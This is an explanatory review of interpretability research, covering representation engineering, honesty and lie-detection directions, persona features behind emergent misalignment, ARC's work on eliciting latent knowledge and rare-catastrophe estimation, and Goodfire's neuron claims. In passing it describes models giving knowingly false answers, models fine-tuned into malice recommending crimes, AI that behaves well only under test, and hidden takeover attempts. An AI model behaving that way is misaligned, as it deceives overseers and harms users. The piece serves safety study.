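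The team said in a footnote that it thought networks have some readable structure, which shows the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. This resembles what Greenblatt had found when he studied "is" and "was". The team was content to use the readable part and ignore or limit the rest, and said its change of direction did not depend on this picture. But the picture does affect what the approach can achieve. Partial understanding may be enough to catch a model's dangerous plans if they depend on the main factors, but if they depend on the messy remainder, success on today's proxy tasks could give false confidence.

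## Dan Hendrycks and representation engineering: studying the whole before the parts

Nanda's team lowered its ambitions after years of trying to explain networks piece by piece. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, had long argued that this was the wrong approach. He and Laura Hiscott made the case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), published two months after the team gave SAEs a lower priority and a month after Amodei predicted an "MRI" for AI. They argue that a neural network is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and that researchers should study its large-scale behaviour first. They would keep some mechanistic research but cut its resources and plan as if it will fail.

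### From complex systems to representations

In a series of posts he co-wrote in 2022, Hendrycks argued that nobody can explain a complex system by analysing its parts separately and combining the results, because the parts interact. He drew on safety engineering, where investigators used to trace an accident to a single root cause. In many industries, they now look for numerous contributing factors, such as an organisation's attitude to safety. He thought deep learning models were complex systems too. The head of the lab where he did his doctorate credited him in *Complex systems are hard to control* as an early proponent of this view, and Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024) has a chapter on it.

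This view led to a research agenda called representation engineering, or RepE. In *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), Hendrycks and his coauthors contrasted two traditions in neuroscience, one that explains thought by the connections between particular neurons and another that explains it by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. They placed mechanistic interpretability in the first tradition and their own work in the second. They thought it unlikely that anyone could fully explain a network in terms of circuits, "even in principle".

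"Representation Engineering" came out in the same month as Anthropic's first study of SAEs, so the later disappointments with SAEs cannot have led Hendrycks to choose a top-down approach, though they may have strengthened his preference for it. In 2022 he had advised the field to pursue a variety of approaches, and in 2023 he and his coauthors wanted both bottom-up and top-down research. By 2025 he was recommending cuts to bottom-up research.

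### Does complexity rule out explanation?

Hendrycks and Hiscott begin with emergence, in which a large system has properties that its components lack. Meteorologists do not follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. This is a good reason not to start with individual weights, but a weaker reason to expect that studying the network at a high level will succeed. *The limited upside of interpretability*, which makes a related argument from biology, notes that high-level descriptions of a gas work because the effects of so many molecules average out. A trained network may be more like an ecosystem, where local interactions often matter too much to average out and high-level models predict only a few things well.

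The same post suggests that future AI systems may be computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict what they will do faster than by running them. A commenter replied that people cannot predict the chess program AlphaZero's moves without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Researchers might be able to learn a similarly coarse fact from a model's internals, such as whether it is checking that it is still in a test.

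Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. Zou and colleagues considered such findings incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. But when researchers switched off GPT-2 small's name movers, backup heads preserved its behaviour, and the researchers found those backups by studying the circuit. Robustness counts against the idea that every part is indispensable, but a robust model can still have distinct parts.

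The argument from tacit knowledge starts from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. Drivers often cannot say why they picked one parking space over the next, so Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could spell out an AI's reasoning step by step. But the drivers are reporting on their own reasoning, and an outside observer with access to every neuron might explain it better. In one small case, Claude gave a wrong account of how it had added two numbers, and Anthropic's researchers found a more accurate one by looking inside the model.

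Their argument from compression starts from the fact that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind may be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph captured the model, they reason, developers could presumably have built a far smaller one.

That is right about an explanation of the whole model, but one behaviour can be explained briefly without explaining the rest. A mechanic can say that a car won't start because its battery is flat, without explaining the rest of the car. A few sentences describe most of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, although the model has over 100 million weights. Like Greenblatt's 99% standard, the argument is stronger against someone who wants to certify that a model has no dangerous behaviour at all, because that person would need thousands of short explanations, which together would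 be long.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's best argument is that compression keeps the main patterns and drops the exceptions, which are often the dangerous ones. Greenblatt reached a similar conclusion from his work on "is" and "was". But representation engineering has this problem too, since it reduces a concept like honesty to a single direction, which is a more drastic summary than most circuits.

### How to find and use a direction

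Suppose a model's activations at some layer are just two numbers. Researchers give the model a statement about Paris twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once to be dishonest, and do the same with a statement about gravity.

| Statement | Told to be honest | Told to be dishonest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Gravity | (4, 6) | (2, 6) | (2, 0) |

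The second number depends on the topic and cancels out, leaving a vector along (1, 0), which becomes the reading direction v. To read a new activation h, the researchers multiply it by v, number by number, and add up the results. An activation of (3.8, 5) scores 3.8, which is above the midpoint of 2.5 between the honest and dishonest examples, so it counts as honest. To steer the model, they add or subtract a multiple of v. Subtracting 2v turns (3.8, 5) into (1.8, 5), which is on the dishonest side.

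Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the differences are noisy. Zou and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis, a method that finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. They first reversed the sign of every other difference, because differences that all pointed the same way would hardly vary. Between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough. Researchers can do all of this without knowing which neurons or weights produce the direction.

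### What the honesty experiments found

The honesty direction distinguished new examples of the two instructions with over 90% accuracy. A harder test was TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. Zou and colleagues ran it on three sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
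| Take the answer the model finds most likely | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 |
| Ask the model how true each answer is | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 |
| Read a truthfulness direction | 58.2 | 54.2 | 69.8 |
| Steer with a fixed direction | 34.1 | 42.4 | – |
| Steer with a direction computed afresh for each input | 47.9 | 54.0 | – |

The activations clearly held information that the model's usual answers did not reflect. But asking the largest model directly, without access to its internals, closed nearly three-quarters of the gap in scores between its usual answers and the reading method. The best steering method raised the 13B model's score by 18.1 points but needed more than three times the computation.

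Zou and colleagues concluded that the models were sometimes dishonest, knowingly giving answers they represented as false. Another possible interpretation is that a model trained to predict human writing represents both what is true and what people tend to say, and repeats the second without anything like an intention to deceive.

They also built a lie detector by adding up honesty scores over 20 middle layers. It responded when the model lied or invented facts, but also when the model was only discussing what might happen if it lied. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in a harmless passage, and they acknowledged that it might not reliably track intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about edge cases of this kind.

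A direction that detects a concept accurately can also be useless for steering the model, so a detector's accuracy does not show that the model uses that direction. In experiments on whether the model distinguished pleasant situations from unpleasant ones, logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, found the most accurate direction, but strengthening or weakening that direction changed the model's behaviour little or not at all. Subtracting the average activation for one kind of situation from the average for the other gave the best results overall.

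### The failures that critics cite

Hendrycks and Hiscott write that the returns from a decade of interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent". Besides the partial Chinchilla circuit and the weak SAE probes, they cite two older failures.

The first concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. A map that shows what the network has learned should then change completely. Maps made with Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same even when every layer was random, and they looked much like the output of a program that only traces the edges in an image.

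Of the methods tested, one other clearly failed, while two, including the simplest, passed. The result therefore does not discredit saliency maps in general, although Hendrycks and Hiscott's summary suggests that it does. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later questioned whether even Guided Backpropagation fails. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, the method highlighted the right one, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. In any case, a saliency map shows which pixels matter, not how the network processes them, so its failure is weak evidence about circuits.

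The second failure is more relevant. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated several neurons in BERT, a Google language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora suggested that it detected questions about the meaning of a song. Its top sentences from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date. Those from novels described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. On average, each neuron they studied showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text.

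This is a serious problem for explanations that rest on top examples, as many of the Clarity team's did. But Bolukbasi and colleagues found the illusion about as often when they replaced neurons with random directions. Two annotators both saw a pattern in the top sentences for 82% of random directions and 80% of neurons, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. One cause was that each collection of sentences occupied its own region of BERT's activations, so a direction could have a consistent meaning in one collection but not in another.

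The finding is therefore at least as much of a problem for representation engineering as for the study of neurons. Contrasting prompts give some protection because they hold the text constant and vary only the instruction, and steering gives more. Zou and colleagues also took truthfulness directions from three sources and got similar accuracy, the sort of check Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend.

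Potts lists several improvements to AI that came from studying networks' internals. For example, the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for a type of non-transformer language model. But he agrees that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer. "Roughly nonexistent" is too harsh a description of the scientific returns, though as of mid-2025 it is nearly accurate for safety.

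### Steering against simply asking

Potts also helped run the broadest comparison of these methods, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested them on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. In the steering test, the model's answers to unrelated requests had to include a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A second model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. In the detection test, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

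| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (0.5–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| RepE's original method | 0.127 | 0.712 |

Prompting beat every way of steering activations by a wide margin. Subtracting one average from another beat SAEs at both tasks, which supports Hendrycks's preference for simple directions. However, his own team's method did not do well, and steered worse than SAEs. Wu and colleagues applied it to randomly paired examples, but Zou and colleagues had found that it works better when the two examples in a pair differ only in the target concept. The results therefore probably understate how well the method can work.

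The comparison also put SAEs at a disadvantage, because it used feature labels from an automatic process that favours individual words over abstract ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervision to choose and label the features, and SAEs then came close to the benchmark's score of 0.615 for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute.

Prompting's win is unsurprising, since a model that follows instructions will mention a bridge when asked. Prompting helps less when the model does not comply. On TruthfulQA, telling the model to be more truthful did not raise its accuracy, but steering did. Anthropic also used steering to suppress Claude's awareness of being tested.

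### Personas behind broad misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o became malicious in general after fine-tuning on insecure code alone. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training on bad advice about topics like health and car maintenance. After training on bad car maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

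To find out why, these OpenAI researchers compared the model's activations before and after the training, using an SAE with 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly caused misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which responded to the speech of morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original model malicious, and subtracting it made the retrained models behave better. Its activity also distinguished all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. With only 5% bad training examples, the feature was already more active, although the behavioural test showed no misalignment.

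Here a high-level trait controlled behaviour across many topics and nobody had to trace a circuit, which looks like a success for representation engineering. But the researchers found the trait's direction with an SAE, the bottom-up tool that Hendrycks and Hiscott had dismissed a month earlier, and reported faster progress with it than with simpler representation engineering. SAEs had an advantage here that they lacked in DeepMind's test on harmful prompts, because nobody knew in advance to look for a persona.

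The models also had no single direction for evil. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, though a sarcasm feature could produce those errors. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. One feature made a model misaligned in 62% of its answers, compared with at most 35% from bad training data. In another model, the three strongest features produced different kinds of misalignment, including megalomania from one and rigid rules about gender from another. About 80% of the features that the researchers had picked as promising did not cause misalignment.

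In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) used contrasting prompts instead of an SAE, before any harmful training. Nadaf told the model, Qwen2.5-14B, that the speaker was either reckless or cautious, then had it read the same answers in both cases. For each of four subjects, four directions out of a possible 5,120 captured the main differences, and the four sets of directions overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would.

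When Nadaf removed these shared directions throughout training on bad data, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the untouched model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. The experiment covered only one model, and removing the directions also stopped it from learning the narrow bad behaviour. Some of the drop in misalignment may therefore have come from the model not learning that behaviour, not just from stopping its spread to other topics.

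### Structure at a middle level

These results count against holism if holism means that a network has no useful parts. If everything in a network depended on everything else, a few directions should not be able to switch a broad trait on and off. A theory of complex systems gives little reason to expect that they could, and even less reason to expect that adding a fixed list of numbers would be enough.

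The results count just as much against the idea that the neuron is the natural unit. A persona is more like a storm, which has a location, a strength and effects that people can forecast, but isn't contained in any single molecule. It is structure at a level between neurons and the behaviour of the whole model. Hendrycks can accept this, because his claim was about where to start, and meteorologists study storms. But it weakens his case for cutting mechanistic research, since SAEs are one way to find such structure.

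A direction is also a short explanation only because it leaves out most of the computation that produces the behaviour. Researchers can use it to adjust the toxic persona, but it doesn't show how the model gets from that persona to a plan to rob a bank. The OpenAI researchers thought that understanding how these features interact to produce behaviour might require studying circuits.

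## The Alignment Research Center: explanations for algorithms instead of people

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could fit an explanation of a whole model into a human mind. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation in Berkeley that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, shares that doubt and has planned its research around it. Its researchers believe that whenever a network does something surprising, there is a structural reason. They want to write that reason down for an algorithm to use, even if the result is as long as the network's list of weights and just as unreadable. ARC's plan depends on favourable answers to the first two of the four questions about readable networks, whether the structure exists and whether researchers can find it, but it no longer requires a person to understand that structure.

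*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) mentions ARC's reputation for being unusually theoretical. Most of ARC's successes so far concern untrained networks.

### The diamond and the camera

ARC's 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* examined how people can get a model to report what it knows. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and tape a photograph of it over the lens. The AI might know the diamond is gone even though the people see nothing wrong.

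People could train the AI to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" by rewarding the answers they judge correct. But the AI could earn the same reward either by reporting what it knows or by predicting what a person watching the camera would believe. The two answers differ only when people are mistaken, and in those cases people would reward the wrong one. Amplification and debate, which Christiano had helped devise, would let people judge more cases correctly, but not when the tampering is too intricate for them to notice even with this help.

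ARC hoped to get around this by looking at causes. Suppose researchers had an explanation that the camera usually shows a diamond because there is one in front of it. An algorithm could then check whether the same explanation covers a new case. The taped photograph produces the same picture for a different reason, so the algorithm would flag it. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. The explanation must be precise enough for a program to apply, but people don't need to be able to read it.

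### Best guesses that can be corrected

A mathematical proof would be precise enough, but nobody knows how to prove much about a large network. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked whether there could be general rules for heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs. A heuristic argument gives a best guess based on the structure of a calculation, and people can revise it when someone points out structure it missed.

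The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a program that raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the alarm goes off for one input in 10¹⁸. Estimating that rate by running the program on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, but estimating the rate of each condition separately would take about three million in total. The estimate that assumes independence could be very wrong, however. If the three conditions always occurred together, the alarm would be a trillion times more common than estimated.

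ARC believes that when a sensible guess is wrong by more than chance can explain, there is a reason, and adding that reason to the argument corrects the guess. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) calls this the no-coincidence principle and credits the name to the mathematician Timothy Gowers. For example, someone might simulate billiard balls, expect them to spread evenly over the table and find that they end up mostly on one side. Christiano argues that people have eventually explained essentially every such surprise. He thinks a network with trillions of parameters is more complex than anything mathematicians have explained, but not different in kind.

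### An average straight from the weights

Consider a single neuron that computes f(x) = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), where the two inputs are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum inside the brackets also follows a bell curve. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation σ is 5. ReLU replaces the negative half with zeros, and the average of the result is

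E[f] = ∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dz = σ/√(2π) = 5/√(2π) ≈ 1.995

This calculation uses the weights and the input distribution, without running the neuron. The alternative is to draw random inputs and average the outputs. The average of f² is 25/2 = 12.5, so the variance of f is 12.5 − 1.995² ≈ 8.52 and its standard deviation is about 2.92. With 100 samples, the standard error is 2.92/√100 ≈ 0.29. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 85,000 samples.

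The difference is larger for rare events. The output exceeds 25 only when the sum is more than five standard deviations above its mean. The formula for the bell curve directly gives the probability of this, about 2.9 in ten million. Someone drawing samples would need about 3.5 million to expect one such output, and after 100 samples would almost certainly estimate the probability as zero.

With more neurons, the relationships between their outputs start to matter. Call the first neuron's output a, let a second neuron compute b = ReLU(−3x₁ − 4x₂), and let a third compute ReLU(a − b). The third neuron's average output is 1.995, because a − b always equals 3x₁ + 4x₂. An estimate that treats a and b as independent and their difference as a bell curve gives the difference a variance of 8.52 + 8.52 = 17.04, and the formula above then gives an average of only 1.65. The estimate is too low because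 it ignores the covariance of a and b, which is −3.98 since whenever one is positive, the other is zero. Including the covariance raises the variance to 17.04 + 2 × 3.98 = 25, and the estimate becomes exact. ARC expects to be able to correct every such failure in this way, though for a large network the correction might fill terabytes.

### Catastrophes that no test has shown

Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one request in a billion and receives a billion requests a day. A test on a million random requests would miss the problem 99.9% of the time, yet the model would cause about one catastrophe a day. Ordinary training also cannot correct behaviour that never appears in its samples. ARC wants to estimate the probability of catastrophe from the network's structure and then train the model to reduce that estimate.

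ARC wants its estimators to be "mechanistic" to guard against models that behave well only in tests. Roughly, this means that the estimates never rely on unseen behaviour resembling the behaviour seen so far. Suppose a simple analysis predicts that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would correct the prediction for only those 100 inputs and leave it at 0 for the rest. Its estimate would be 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, which is almost 0. It would return 1 only if there were a structural reason to expect the same output on the other inputs.

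When a commenter on *Returning to ARC* asked what such an explanation would mean for a chess program, ARC replied that it should let an algorithm estimate the program's chance of winning from a given position with less computation than playing many games. It would not teach a person the rules of chess. If the program stopped trying to win in certain positions, the estimate for those positions would fall, without any output describing the program as trying or not trying.

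### The matching sampling principle

Until 2025 ARC had no standard for deciding whether a mechanistic estimate was good enough. The matching sampling principle supplies one. It says that for every network design there is an estimator, and for every set of weights a short explanation, such that the estimator does at least as well as sampling. In more detail:

1. The explanation is no longer than the list of weights, up to a constant factor.
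2. For a chosen tolerance ε, the estimator takes about as long as running the network on 1/ε² random inputs.
3. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what sampling would achieve on average.
4. The estimator is mechanistic.

In the single-neuron example, 100 samples correspond to ε = 0.1, so the permitted squared error is 0.01 × 8.52 ≈ 0.085, the square of the standard error of 0.29.

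Stated this way, the principle has a loophole, since the explanation could simply be the right answer. ARC therefore divides the input into a context c and a random part x. One explanation has to serve for all contexts, and the estimator has to match sampling on average over random choices of c:

average over c of (estimate − true average over x)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance over x

An explanation no longer than a network's weights is too short to list the answer for every context, so it has to describe something more general about the network.

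ARC aims only to match sampling because some calculations contain randomness that allows no shortcut. It expects an estimator that matches sampling everywhere to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit. The principle's relevance to safety depends on this expectation, because merely matching sampling would not help find a one-in-a-billion catastrophe.

### Random networks

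ARC has made the most progress on networks with random weights. Its method, cumulant propagation, extends the calculation with a, b and their covariance. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution: the first-order ones are means, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, until it reaches the mean of the output. It keeps only cumulants up to some order K. This works well in wide networks because each neuron adds up so many inputs that the sum's distribution is close to a bell curve, so leaving out the higher-order cumulants causes little error.

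At ARC, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that the squared error of their method falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of neurons in each layer. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently strict error tolerance, their best version needs about n times less computation than sampling. The proof covers neurons with polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, it began to do worse than sampling at the highest order they tried.

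They also estimated the probability that an output exceeds a high threshold. For events that happen about once in 570,000 inputs, the method's typical error was under 30% with roughly the computation needed for 5,695 samples, while sampling with the same amount of computation does worse than guessing that the probability is zero.

In June 2026 ARC opened a contest to improve on these methods. Entrants could use any method, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. The first full phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries tended to be variations on sampling. The organisers then made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, partly to make methods like ARC's more competitive.

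The prediction was about the best possible algorithm, so a few months of entries cannot refute it. But the first phase is evidence against the idea that avoiding sampling already helps in deep networks, and any later success would be weaker evidence for it because the rules changed.

A more basic limitation is that a random network has learned nothing. ARC has also beaten or matched sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating the fraction of possible answers that satisfy a random set of logical conditions. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* that these problems have no learned parameters either. The estimator therefore needs no explanation, and its success provides little evidence about whether explanations exist for what training produces.

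### Trained networks and real data

In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and the inductive step is to update the estimate as training changes the weights. Hilton expects the inductive step to be much harder.

So far ARC has partial results for a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which training adjusts only the weights after that layer. Cumulant propagation may fail even there, because training can make the higher-order cumulants the important ones. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer of ARC wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure and pass it to an estimator, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

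*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, an earlier paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compared two ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs from trained language models. Importance sampling favors inputs that are more likely to produce the output, then corrects for that bias. Activation extrapolation fits a simple distribution to the model's internal numbers and uses it to estimate the probability of extreme values. Both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better of the two. But it requires finding at least some examples of the rare output, which may be impossible for the catastrophes that matter most. ARC later moved to simpler networks and theory, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*.

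Another gap is how to handle real inputs. Researchers have to measure how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice, because they can't deduce it from the network's weights. Winer proposes using samples to learn about the world but not about the model, since training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, and nothing has shaped the world to fool them. For instance, if researchers know that an input follows a bell curve with an unknown mean, they can estimate the mean from data and calculate the rest. ARC has spent very little time on realistic versions of this.

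Mechanistic anomaly detection, the original answer to the diamond problem, is "mostly on the back burner". Winer wrote that nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The work on sampling deals with catastrophes too rare to observe, which is a different problem from catastrophes that look harmless when observed. ARC hopes to estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. That would reveal many takeover attempts, but not one that a thorough investigation would miss, so the problem of the thief with the photograph remains.

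One commenter on Christiano's post objected that alignment depends on what people want and on the situation, so analysing a model's computation can't reveal whether the model is aligned. Someone does have to give an estimator a precise question, and Winer thinks the most neglected part of ARC's plan is choosing what to align a model to. The objection is weaker for catastrophes such as a coup, which people can recognise without a complete theory of human values.

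### Why watch the training

Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that it still works but nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can learn more from its code than from running it. This technique is called indistinguishability obfuscation. A neural network is a program, so someone could in principle scramble its weights this way. An inspector with every weight could then learn no more than someone who could only try inputs.

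ARC therefore plans to run a second algorithm alongside training, which would record each piece of structure as it appears and build up the explanation. Similarly, someone who saw a program before it was scrambled can know what it does, even if no one could work it out from the scrambled version. If the second algorithm took as long as training, the cost of producing a model would roughly double, which ARC considers a small increase compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe.

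A full record of a network's training is not enough to explain it usefully. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned without a dataset. The rules of its games, its learning method and a random seed determine every weight, so a short program can describe AlphaZero completely. But anyone using that description would have to repeat the whole training run. Winer guesses that a good explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last and faster to run.

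The obfuscation argument shows that no method is guaranteed to explain every possible set of weights. It does not show that ordinary training hides anything that thoroughly, and the features Anthropic and OpenAI have found in finished models suggest that it doesn't. The argument matters more if a capable model could influence its own training or if somebody has planted a hidden trigger. It also implies that ARC's strongest guarantees would be available only to those who can observe training, so a company that downloads a model's weights could not produce those guarantees on its own.

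### What could count against the principle

An unexplained surprise cannot refute the no-coincidence principle, because someone may still find an explanation. Christiano's appeal to history has a similar weakness, since people remember the puzzles that someone solved.

The principle makes a definite claim about which surprises need a reason, and some do not. ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a simple analysis predicts 50%. If all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs were separate cases, a gap that large could not be luck. But if the circuit ignores all but ten of the bits, there are only 1,024 separate cases, and that many coin flips would typically miss 50% by about 1.6 percentage points, which is more than the circuit does. The only structure to explain is that the other 90 bits do not matter.

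The matching sampling principle is more specific, but it depends on the term "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Ordinary sampling already meets the principle's requirements on time and error without any explanation, so the claim is interesting only because the estimator must also be mechanistic. Until the term is defined, nobody can prove that no such estimator exists.

ARC tried to close this gap with a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N after N samples, so the sum of these errors over N = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that a better estimator could keep this sum finite. Researchers, or AI systems working for them, could then have searched for estimators that met this purely formal test, hoping that they would be mechanistic.

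On December 4, 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues announced in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to the conjecture. They checked it with the proof checker Lean and concluded that it was a fundamental obstacle rather than a loophole in the wording. They regard it as only a small reason to doubt the matching sampling principle, which is reasonable because matching sampling is a weaker claim than beating it. But the principle is also harder to test than the conjecture, which could be tested formally.

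The work had taken about a person-year, and ARC called it a strategic mistake to spend so much effort on a formal problem that AI systems would probably soon be able to solve. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work and preparing to use more capable AI. The mathematical result had less effect on the researchers' beliefs than AI progress had on their work.

Small trained networks offer a more practical test. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. ARC more or less understands one with 32 parameters but not one with 432, which picks out the second-largest of ten numbers. ARC wants to capture all the structure a network has learned, a stricter standard than most researchers use. It therefore cannot set aside the long tail of messy rules that Greenblatt found in small language models, although Nanda's team was willing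 to. Repeated failure on networks this small would be strong evidence that people cannot find the explanations efficiently, but much weaker evidence that none exist.

Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives less than even odds that finding an explanation for a network is not much harder than training it. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. He returned to lead ARC in 2026 anyway, because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

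## Goodfire in 2026: the claim that neurons were readable all along

On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that people can already read most of a large network, whereas ARC's research assumes they will never be able to read one. He also argued that he and others had been wrong to give up on neurons. Cammarata had worked on the Circuits project at OpenAI and was now at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools.

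Cammarata presented his essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as a working hypothesis. He contrasted examining a network's neurons and connections directly with training a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and studying the features it finds. The field had moved to training second models because of superposition, the idea that a network puts unrelated things in one neuron merely because they seldom interfere. Researchers could learn little from what such a neuron responds to. But if a neuron's responses belong together for a reason, researchers can skip the second model.

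### The car circuit and the cat-and-car neuron

The best-known evidence for superposition in a real network was a single circuit. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues showed that InceptionV1 spreads its car signal across neurons that seemed to detect dogs, and they thought later neurons could recover "car" from the combination. Cammarata now says he never saw another circuit like it and knows of nobody who has published one.

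To store a feature this way, a network must write it onto several neurons and later read it back. Suppose a car raises three dog neurons by 0.5 each, while a dog raises only one of them by 1.5. A later neuron could recover "car" by responding only when all three are moderately active. Cammarata reports that no neuron in InceptionV1 reads the combination this way, so the spread-out signal was not a stored copy of the car feature.

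The Chinese technology journalist Gao Yunyi (高允毅, 2026) reported in *推翻一切！* that Goodfire found the supposed dog neurons respond to objects that face the camera and have two symmetrical sides. Researchers had taken them for dog detectors because the training photographs contain so many dogs that feature visualisation kept producing dogs. Goodfire's AI agents traced the signals and cut connections to see what changed. They found that the car signal gains the information that the car is facing forward, then passes into both the car circuit and the dog circuit.

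The other famous example was a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Gao Yunyi, Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. His team adjusted feature visualisation to stay closer to how real photographs activate the neuron, and looked for images that lower its activation. Pointed fox faces, flames and the spreading jets of a fireboat all excite the neuron, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it. The fireboat is good evidence, because someone who thought the neuron detected cats and cars would not have predicted it. It is less obvious how the cat legs that *Zoom In* also listed fit the new explanation.

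If these readings are right, they remove the main examples of superposition from InceptionV1, but they do not refute superposition in general. The toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022 did pack several features into each neuron. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can respond to several features without superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents two features as the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, so both look polysemantic, yet the network has a separate dimension for each feature, so the features need not overlap.

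### How a neuron might come to detect several things

Cammarata attributes most apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends its response during training to something related, then to something related to that. One neuron in a language model began by detecting "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron was an arbitrary mixture.

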